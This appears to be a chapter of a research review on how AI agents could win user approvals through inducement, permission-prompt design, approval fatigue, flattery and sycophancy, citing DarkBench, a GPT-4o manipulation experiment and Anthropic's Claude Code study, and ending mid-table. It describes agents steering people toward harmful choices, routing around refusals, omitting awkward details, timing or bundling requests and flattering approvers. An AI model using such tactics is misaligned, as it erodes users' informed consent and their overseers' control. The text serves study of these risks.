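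The FTC alleged that Amazon interrupted shoppers on their way to checkout with an unavoidable page offering Prime. A prominent orange button, which often mentioned free shipping or a free trial, enrolled them. A much less noticeable blue link let them decline and stated that they would not get free shipping. Shoppers who were not members saw at least one offer to join, and often several, before they could place an order. On phones, Amazon often put the price and renewal terms at the very bottom of the page, where people had to scroll to find them. When it announced the suit, the FTC said that in some cases the button that completed a purchase did not clearly state that it also enrolled the shopper.

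Courthouse News reports that, by the FTC's count, customers could join Amazon's membership programme in one or two clicks, but cancelling took six clicks across four pages with 15 options. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war, and used it to offer members discounted prices if they stayed.

The allegations combine false belief, effort and reward. People who didn't know they had joined were tricked, while those who knew they wanted to leave but gave up on the third page were put off by the effort. Free shipping is harder to classify. It is part of what Prime sells, so it is a legitimate reason to join, whereas finishing work early is not a legitimate reason for an engineer to open a database. But the shopper gets free shipping on today's order and pays the membership fees later, so present bias would make the offer look better than it is.

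Amazon settled in September 2025, days after the trial opened. The FTC announced a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people, an average of about $43 each. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) notes that neither the company nor the two executives named in the suit admitted guilt. Amazon said it worked "incredibly hard" to make joining and cancelling clear and simple.

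A revised order later raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200 and made the remaining payments automatic, as Lake reports in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers*. The FTC (2026) announced more payments that September.

Under the settlement, Amazon must show a clear button for declining Prime, and the button can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The company must also disclose the price and renewal terms during enrolment, and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. These changes deal with false beliefs and unequal effort, but still let Amazon offer free shipping to people who join.

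The case shows that such designs can affect a great many people when real money is at stake. It is weaker evidence about any single design, because Amazon used several at once and the 35 million include both people who joined unintentionally and people who had trouble leaving.

### Dark patterns in chatbots

Language models can produce similar patterns in text. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 14 models from five companies do so. The researchers precisely described each of six patterns, then wrote prompts by hand to provoke it. They used language models to generate more prompts from these examples, and reviewed and sometimes rephrased the results. This produced 660 prompts.

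Each model answered each prompt once, for a total of 9,240 conversations. Ideally, three other language models would have scored the answers, but the scorers (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) were among the models tested. Human experts reviewed samples of the scoring. The researchers found signs of bias in at least one case, where the Gemini scorer judged brand bias in its own family of models more leniently than the other two scorers.

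| Pattern | What the scorers looked for | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | 52–94% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% | 41–97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material, such as misinformation or advice on committing crimes | 55% | 15–86% |
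| Anthropomorphism | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or something else other than a chatbot | 35% | 1–76% |
| Brand bias | Making the developer's own products look better than competitors' | 29% | 1–64% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 1–32% |

The average rate across all six patterns was 48%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate (30%), while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest (61%). These models are now several generations old, so the rates do not describe current ones. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the average does not mean that half of ordinary conversations contained one. They also tested the models without the private instructions that companies add to their chatbot products, which can change how a model behaves.

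Some of the six patterns are more relevant to inducement than others. Sneaking gives the user a false picture of a text, and harmful generation need not steer the user at all. User retention and sycophancy are closer, because friendliness and agreement please the user immediately, although their definitions also cover dishonesty. None of the six patterns covers offering a benefit in exchange for permission. Kran and colleagues did not test for nagging or for "confirmshaming", which means wording a refusal to make people feel bad about choosing it, but they suggest that both might appear in models built for other products.

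DarkBench measures how often a system tries a form of influence (propensity). No users took part, so it doesn't measure how often those attempts change what people believe or do (efficacy). A friendly remark that DarkBench counts as user retention might have no effect on anyone.

### Advice from an agent with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured how effectively AI can manipulate people's decisions in a randomised experiment with 233 people. Each participant considered three invented situations, either about shopping (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or about emotional problems (such as a conflict with a close friend). Each situation had four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

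The researchers built three agents from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told the neutral agent to give unbiased help. They told the manipulative agent to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and promised it 100 points for succeeding, 50 if the person chose any other harmful option and none if they chose the good one. The third agent had the same aim and points, plus a list of established manipulation strategies, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt. All three received the results of the participant's personality questionnaire.

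| Agent | Shopping: harmful shift | Shopping: beneficial shift | Emotional: harmful shift | Emotional: beneficial shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative with strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

A harmful shift occurred when a participant's favourite changed from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. The manipulative agent raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 33 percentage points in shopping decisions and 30 in emotional ones. Adding a list of strategies raised neither rate further, so GPT-4o could evidently work out its own methods when given only an aim.

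One of the harmful shopping options closely resembles the trades in the previous section. It cost less than the good option at first, but its mandatory subscription would eventually take the buyer over budget. The other two were a product that showed signs of being a scam and one with expensive features the buyer didn't need. The overall rates combine all three, so they don't show how much of the effect came from a low initial price.

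The agent with the list used mostly pleasant tactics. In shopping conversations, 29.8% of its replies tried to associate the target option with good feelings, such as by asking people to imagine how happy it would make them. Another 13.7% used charm or flattery. Only 3.9% contained fabricated information, and 3.0% created false urgency. In emotional conversations, appeals to good feelings and charm together made up 61% of replies.

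The experiment doesn't show that the agent's pleasantness changed people's minds, because the researchers did not vary its tactics independently. The agent also diverted attention from drawbacks in 23.1% of its shopping replies and presented them as advantages in 15.8%, and either tactic could have had a larger effect than the pleasantness. The agent did not make its compliments conditional on agreement, so they were closer to the chocolate that interviewers gave people before asking for their passwords than to a discount for saying yes.

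Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. In the shopping group, the share was 86.8% for the plain manipulative agent and 78.9% for the one with strategies, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. When asked for their general impressions, 13.2% of those who used the plain manipulative agent and 28.9% of those who used the one with strategies mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them. The researchers did not ask about this directly, so more people may have had suspicions. The manipulation may have been easier to notice in the agent with strategies, but the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance.

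The participants had no money at stake and were choosing for an imaginary person whose needs the researchers had written down. They might have resisted more if they had been spending their own savings, or less if they had been tired and in a hurry. The researchers also told the agents to manipulate people, so the results show how such an agent can affect people's stated preferences, but not how often an ordinary agent would try. Nobody in the experiment gave an agent permission to act, which is a different decision from taking its advice.

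### What changes in a conversation

An agent can write a new message for each person and adjust it after every reply, while a website usually shows many people the same few screens or the same cookie banner. If an engineer worries that database access is risky, for example, the agent can talk about backups.

Sabour and colleagues found that their agent adapted to the subject, which is easier than adapting to an individual. It used guilt and good feelings more in emotional conversations, and urgency and diversion more in shopping. All three agents had the personality results, so the experiment can't show whether having them made manipulation more effective. Testing this would require another group whose manipulative agent didn't have them.

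Conversations are also harder to inspect. The FTC could describe the colour and position of Amazon's button, and the settlement could forbid one sentence on it. If a developer forbids an agent from writing "you can finish early if you approve", it may write "this would take care of the rest of your evening" instead. DarkBench took one answer from each model for each prompt, using settings meant to make the answers reproducible. In everyday use, the same model might phrase a request in many ways, some of them harmless. An inspector would have to read a large sample of real conversations, with enough context to tell what information the agent had about the person. Tests for such cues are possible, but they have to recognise the offer in any wording.

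An advantage of a conversation over a banner is that the person can ask questions. An engineer can ask what happens if they refuse, whether narrower access would be enough, or why the agent mentioned the time. Honest answers would correct a false impression and might make an inducement less tempting. But this helps only if the engineer thinks to ask and the agent answers truthfully, and many inducements rely on the fact that asking takes effort.

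An agent may also use the pattern without any designer having intended it. Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition refers to designers who act knowingly, and the FTC said Amazon's internal documents showed that executives and employees had knowingly discussed the problems. One comment called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world". If a model has learned to offer inducements without anyone deciding that it should, there may be no comparable document.

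Kran and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, because a model's answers alone can't show what its developers intended. Models from the same company had similar rates of dark patterns, which could equally reflect the company's values or, as the researchers suggest, shared training data and methods.

People still design much of the interface around the conversation. When an agent asks for access to a database, it may write the explanation itself, but its developers choose which buttons appear below the explanation, their order and how soon the agent can ask again. An approver could therefore see a persuasive message that nobody planned above an "Always" button that the developers made easier to click than "Never".

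## Permission requests and the convenience of saying yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment for the company, paid testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands that appeared on their screens. These figures are good evidence that people pay little attention when saying yes is easy. They don't show that agents take advantage of this inattention, because no agent in the experiment offered anyone a benefit for agreeing.

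### From request to rule

In manual mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files freely but stops it before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions that can start almost any program). Claude Code first checks the action against the user's saved rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule prompts the user, and an "allow" rule lets the action run. If rules conflict, the strictest applies.

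Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt for `npm test`, a command that runs a software project's tests. The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and a question about whether to proceed. The user then has four choices:

| Answer | What happens now | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The command runs | The same command brings up another prompt |
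| Yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *` | The command runs | Any command starting with `npm test` runs without a prompt, in this and future sessions on the same project |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs | An automated classifier reviews actions in place of the user |
| No | The agent stops, unless the user types a comment | The same command brings up another prompt |

The dialog makes it easier to approve a command than to refuse it. Both answers that reduce future prompts are forms of "yes", so someone who never wants the command to run has to open a separate menu and add a "deny" rule. A plain "no" also halts the work, so a user who wants to refuse the command but have the agent continue has to type a comment.

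Even after a user refuses one action, an agent may look for another way to do the same thing. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another way, for example when it can finish the task without a password file. But a user who wants to rule out the whole approach can't easily express that with a single "no".

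### Why "always allow" is a trade

Choosing "don't ask again" takes about as much effort as choosing "yes", and it saves the user time from the next prompt onward. If an agent runs the tests 30 times in an afternoon and each prompt takes 10 seconds, the user saves almost 5 minutes that day. The rule then stays in place for work that the user hasn't thought of yet. Present bias would lead the user to give too little weight to the risks of that later work, and the user may also forget that the rule exists.

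The permission can be much broader than it looks. `npm test` runs whatever the project's files define as its tests, so the same rule covers different code if those files change. A rule that allows any command starting with `python` is broader still, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Anthropic considers such rules essentially the same as allowing every shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an "allow" rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about 1 percentage point a week.

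An approval that expired in the evening would have saved the same 5 minutes. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user stops prompts for file edits, the approval expires at the end of the session, but the equivalent approval for shell commands is permanent. Anthropic limits the risk in other ways. It offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, and users can review and remove their rules later.

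Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept its access to a folder whenever the user reopened an old session. As far as they could tell, the user could permanently remove that access only through the operating system's controls or by uninstalling the app.

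*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who switched off deletion protection in Cursor, another coding tool, so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic published its figures in August 2026 to support the switch to auto mode. The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless, because most requests are probably safe and routine. If 97% of them were, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97%.

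Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users are clearly willing to say no to the agent, but the two rates measure different things, since people can reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way. A plan is also easier to judge than a line of code, and rejecting one early wastes little work.

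The experiment is better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew somebody was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

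Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, and neither blocked the other 110.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands probably weren't harder to recognise. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, testers who saw 50 or more prompts may have differed from those who saw fewer, for example by working faster and reading less.

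Real users also turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point used the mode that bypasses them or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% covers very different choices, since it includes people who only stopped prompts for one harmless test command.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that inattention has consequences in real use. However, users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

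The experiment probably overstates how careless people are with their own work. The testers had no code or customers to protect, and may have trusted the organisers not to give them anything dangerous. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and the comparison favours it. Even so, the testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real users could block three times as many and still miss most of them.

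The study provides little evidence about inducement. Every tester could move on by approving, and the researchers didn't vary how attractive this was between testers. To measure the effect of an inducement, they would have had to show some testers a command alone and others the same command with an offer of fewer prompts.

### Approval fatigue

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability of human oversight. The fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study fits this description, but even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, or never expected a permission prompt to matter.

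Reviewer fatigue can make a stricter system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose one system asks about every action, and its tired reviewer catches 5% of the dangerous ones. Another asks only about the actions it rates riskiest. It lets 10% of the dangerous ones through without asking, and its reviewer catches 17% of the rest. The second system stops about 15% of dangerous actions, three times as many as the first. The catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment, but the 10% is invented, and the result would reverse if the second system failed to ask about most dangerous actions.

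Developers describe the same decline in their own attention. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. People tend to overestimate their own diligence, so the true decline may well be larger.

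Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Someone who has clicked "yes" forty times may want the agent to have that permission, or may just want to get on with the work. A system that learned from those clicks could grant lasting access that the person never considered.

Experience may also change how people supervise agents. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that, in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them evidently watch the agent and step in instead of approving its actions in advance. This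 can work when they can undo a mistake, but stepping in after a deletion may be too late.

Showing people fewer permission requests doesn't necessarily make them stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones, while those who saw only the 10 that an AI reviewer had passed on to them approved 46.1%.

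Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the difference between these two groups is small. The approvals may also have had little to do with inattention. In the first group, 88.2% approved the most popular extra, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 20.6% approved a public post about the trip. People seem to have judged whether each extra was useful or risky, not just whether they had asked for it.

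### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Where the outcome of an incident or attack was known, 40% of the damage was irreversible.

The researchers found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval, and in 31, the user faced a prompt that didn't explain what the action would do. Some cases had both problems. The AI model's own mistakes contributed to 168 of the 290 cases, and failures in the surrounding software contributed to 218.

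Paying closer attention would not have prevented every bad approval. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Codex once asked to replace one word in one file and showed the user a long, dense command. One of the possible answers would have let it run `sed -i`, which can edit any file the user can, without asking again. A user who didn't understand the command could save time by agreeing, but had no good way to judge what they were giving up.

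Zhong and colleagues plausibly conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, but the reports are weak evidence for this. People are more likely to publish a disaster than an uneventful session, so the reports can't show how risky automatic approval is. Many users may also have turned on automatic approval for speed before they had seen many prompts. The 80 cases do show that people use automatic approval on machines with files they can't replace.

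### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who has forgotten how the system works can't recover overnight, as a tired one can. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents gradually erodes the abilities that supervision requires. People who let an agent do the work get less practice at it and lose track of what the agent has done and why, so they are poorly prepared to step in when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

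If Mitchell and colleagues are right, approval becomes more tempting over time even if the agent's behaviour never changes. An engineer who works with a database every day might need 3 minutes to check a request, but might need 20 after leaving that work to an agent for a year. Approving without checking would then save 20 minutes instead of 3, and the engineer would be less likely to notice the problems a check is meant to catch.

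Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and they draw much of their evidence from research on chatbots and older forms of automation. One study they cite measured reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but this doesn't show that engineers lose the ability to review database requests. They also cite much more relevant research on developers who became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review.

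They also discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent needs the person to authorise actions and keep track of a plan with many steps. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. Experienced users who interrupt their agents more often may already be adapting. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow the same people for months and regularly test whether they could still catch errors without help.

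### How an agent could raise the price of saying no

A person who refuses an agent's request may lose time, progress or freedom from further requests. The developer determines part of this loss by designing the prompt. The agent can affect the rest by changing how it words its requests, how much it asks for, which requests it combines and when it asks. Researchers have tested some of these factors, mostly without letting the agent choose them.

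Wording has the most relevant experiment. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied the full invoices into a file, then asked to send that file to the auditor. The recipient was approved and the file name looked harmless, so only the earlier steps revealed the problem. The researchers gave each of four groups a different version of the prompt:

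| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

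People with more information approved fewer unsafe requests but took longer over each decision. The last version took about 17 seconds longer per request than the short description, or 14 minutes over 50 requests, and participants rated the work as considerably more demanding. An agent that leaves out awkward details therefore makes its request easier to answer and more likely to be approved. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had 20 people in each group and no analysis plan registered in advance. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance.

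The experiment varied information, and none of the prompts offered a benefit for agreeing. Anthropic has tested the effect of an agent's own words on a software classifier, but not on people in that test. Auto mode's classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or its descriptions of commands, because Anthropic worried that the agent could talk it into a bad decision. The classifier became worse at catching overreach when Anthropic let it see the agent's messages and the output of its tools. Anthropic added both together, so the messages may not have been the cause. In manual mode, a human approver sees the description next to the command.

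Asking for broad access can also make refusal inconvenient. An engineer who refuses an agent full access to a database may have to approve each table separately. Granting full access then looks like a way to save time, even if the job needs only two tables. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) comes close to testing this effect by asking people about 20 requests for data, 5 of which included unnecessary data. That can show whether people object to excessive requests, but testing whether convenience persuades people to approve them would also require varying how many later prompts the broader access saved.

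An agent can bundle a questionable action with one the user wants. A single shell command can contain several others, and a user who refuses it loses the useful parts too. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for such a command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval. One answer can therefore create up to five lasting permissions, though this is safer than saving one vague rule.

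Bundling might also make people more careful. A plan is a bundle of actions, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests. An agent might therefore avoid scrutiny more easily by splitting its work into harmless-looking steps, as in the invoice example. Hossain and colleagues did not compare split and bundled versions of the same work, so their results can't show which would win more approvals.

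Timing could be the easiest of these to exploit. A request is harder to refuse when a deadline is close or the work has just failed. Some coding agents run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files they can reach. If a command fails there, the software offers to run it again outside the sandbox, just when saying yes would get the work moving. Zhong and colleagues conclude from their reports that these repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox.

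*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared checks during a task with a single check at the end, and 39 of 48 participants preferred the checks during the task. The study measured time and errors, but not whether an agent wins more approvals by choosing a good moment to ask. Anthropic's testers did approve more dangerous commands later in their sessions, but the researchers, not an agent, chose when those commands appeared.

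An agent could also tire users by asking about trivial actions until choosing "always allow" is a relief. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that Google DeepMind expects attackers to design attacks that create this fatigue. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work with people, would penalise such an agent because it scores each permission request from 0 to 2 for whether it was timely and necessary. It scores only the agent's requests, so it doesn't measure how many trivial ones a person would put up with before giving the agent lasting access.

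## Flattery and validation

An agent can add a compliment to any request, whereas it can offer its approver fewer prompts only if the software has a setting for that. A compliment takes only a few words and immediately gives the approver a moment's pleasure. Experiments with shops, chatbots and 1990s computers show fairly consistently that people enjoy praise and agreement, even when they can see the motive. There is much less evidence that praise wins approvals, and the closest experimental test found no detectable effect.

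### Compliments that people see through

In 2010 Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published a series of experiments on insincere flattery. Participants read a department store leaflet that complimented their fashion sense. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised that the store was flattering them to sell clothes.

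Participants liked the store at first, even though its motive for complimenting them was obvious. HKUST (2010) reports that those given only five seconds to answer each question rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more positively than those who could take as long as they wanted. Chan and Sengupta conclude that the compliment produces a favourable first reaction, and the motive then produces a more sceptical judgment. In the abstract included in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, they write that the first reaction persists alongside the sceptical one.

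In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that hadn't flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% picked the flattering store, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta's explanation is that the sceptical judgment is harder to recall after a few days, while the good feeling remains.

If approvals work the same way, a compliment in a permission request may have little effect, because the approver decides while the motive is still obvious. Compliments from earlier in the week could work better. But picking a coupon carries no risk, and the samples may have been small. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* reports that one of the studies had 55 students.

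Participants were also less susceptible to the flattery if they had first written about a trait they valued in themselves, and more susceptible if they had written about something they wanted to change. An engineer who has just broken something may therefore be easier to flatter than one who is having a good day, and this is also when an agent is likely to ask for permission to fix the problem.

Flattery can work when it comes from a machine. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people do a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or generic feedback. People in the insincere group knew that the praise had nothing to do with their performance, but they were still in a better mood than people who got generic feedback, thought they had performed better and rated the computer more highly. They responded much like the people who received sincere praise.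 The experiment was small, with about 14 people in each group, and it measured only feelings and opinions.

The same researchers, Fogg and Nass, measured behaviour in a separate experiment with 76 people (*How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, 1997). A computer first searched the web for each participant and returned either very useful or mediocre information. Participants could then help a computer by comparing colours on its screen. Those who had received very useful information completed an average of 11.0 comparisons if they stayed at the same computer and 5.9 if they moved to an identical one.

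The colour experiment suggests that people can feel indebted to software as well as to an interviewer who gives them chocolate. However, the computer had given them useful help rather than praise, and returning the favour took only about 44 extra seconds.

### Praise, agreement and endorsement

An agent can praise a person, as in "you know this database better than anyone". It can agree with something they believe, such as that last night's backup is complete. It can endorse something they have done or plan to do, such as skipping a review. Praise contains no information about the person's request, true or false. But if the backup is incomplete, agreeing that it's complete deprives the person of a fact they need, and endorsing the skipped review makes it less likely that anyone will go back and do it.

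In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) divide sycophancy slightly differently, according to whether the AI uncritically goes along with a user's factual claims, judgments or feelings. They distinguish flattery from deception, because a flatterer can exaggerate a real strength without inventing anything, and from empathy, which aims to understand a person and not just to please them.

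Du and colleagues also observe that human flatterers often take the initiative, for example by steering a conversation towards something they can praise. AI sycophancy is mostly reactive, since the model waits for the user to express a view before agreeing with it. This makes it less useful to an agent that wants permission. An agent with a habit of agreeing will tend to drop its request if the engineer replies that the access is too risky, though the same habit leads it to say yes if the engineer replies "that's probably fine, isn't it?" Reactive sycophancy can therefore remove an approver's last doubt, but the agent would have to volunteer praise to win over a reluctant approver.

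The agent could also make its praise depend on the answer. If it tells an engineer, "Someone with your experience will see that this is safe," the compliment applies only if the engineer approves, whereas a compliment about last week's work applies either way.

### When an AI endorses what people have done

Endorsement can change what people intend to do, at least in personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment for the version published in *Science* that March, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

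The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorse users' behaviour. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the forum had decided that the poster was. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The researchers also gave the models statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent. Among the replies that clearly took a side, 47% endorsed the action. The tests ran between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the rates don't describe current models.

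In two of the experiments, people imagined having written one of four such posts, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as the opposite. Participants then rated how right they had been and how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves.

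| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher with support | 28% lower with support |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher with support | 21% lower with support |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher with support | 10% lower with support |

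People who read supportive replies rated them 9–15% better, reported 6–9% more trust in the AI, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read support.

Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much. A warm tone did not significantly change that judgment either. This suggests that the endorsement itself changed people's minds, and that an agent could have the same effect while sounding formal.

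The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral chatbot. They compared an AI that supported people with one that told them they had behaved badly, so some of the difference may come from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often saw them as supportive. They also checked that their supportive chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did, which makes the critical chatbot the more artificial of the two.

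If an engineer began to doubt a bad decision to give an agent lasting access to a database, the agent could similarly reply that the decision was reasonable at the time. The engineer might then be less likely to revoke the access. These experiments did not include such decisions, and people may care less about being right about a database than about being right in a quarrel with a friend.

### Why people choose the AI that agrees with them

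Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. They ran five experiments between January and April 2026, with a total of 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations. Every experiment used the same version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side. Two experiments also included a challenging chatbot that questioned what the user said.

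When 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted, they valued understanding and recognition far more from people close to them than from an AI. But another 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of a chatbot, and those who used the sycophantic version reported much more understanding and recognition, though they didn't find its information any better. In a third experiment, with 592 people, those who had just used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

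The longest experiment lasted three weeks. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, choosing from topics in which someone had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to act on the advice. They were no more certain of their own views.

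The stronger intention to act is the result most relevant to approvals, because it suggests that an AI can make people more willing to act without making them more certain of anything. But a sycophantic chatbot also tends to recommend what the user already wanted to do, and people follow such advice more easily no matter who gives it.

After three weeks, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. The difference from the neutral group was a modest 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people.

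In the last experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which, then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely than others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

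Ibrahim and colleagues also provide some evidence that criticism explains part of what Cheng and colleagues found. In another experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral version did. These measures differ from feeling in the right or wanting to apologise, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

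### How sycophantic newer models are

The most recent study, Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), compared GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions to three instructed versions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, another was told to be supportive but could still mention problems gently, and the third was told to agree even at the expense of the facts.

| Instructions | Validated the user | Accepted the user's assumptions | Told both sides of the same conflict that they weren't at fault | Correct after repeated pushback |
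|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 50.1% | 20.3% | 19.4% | 81.9% |
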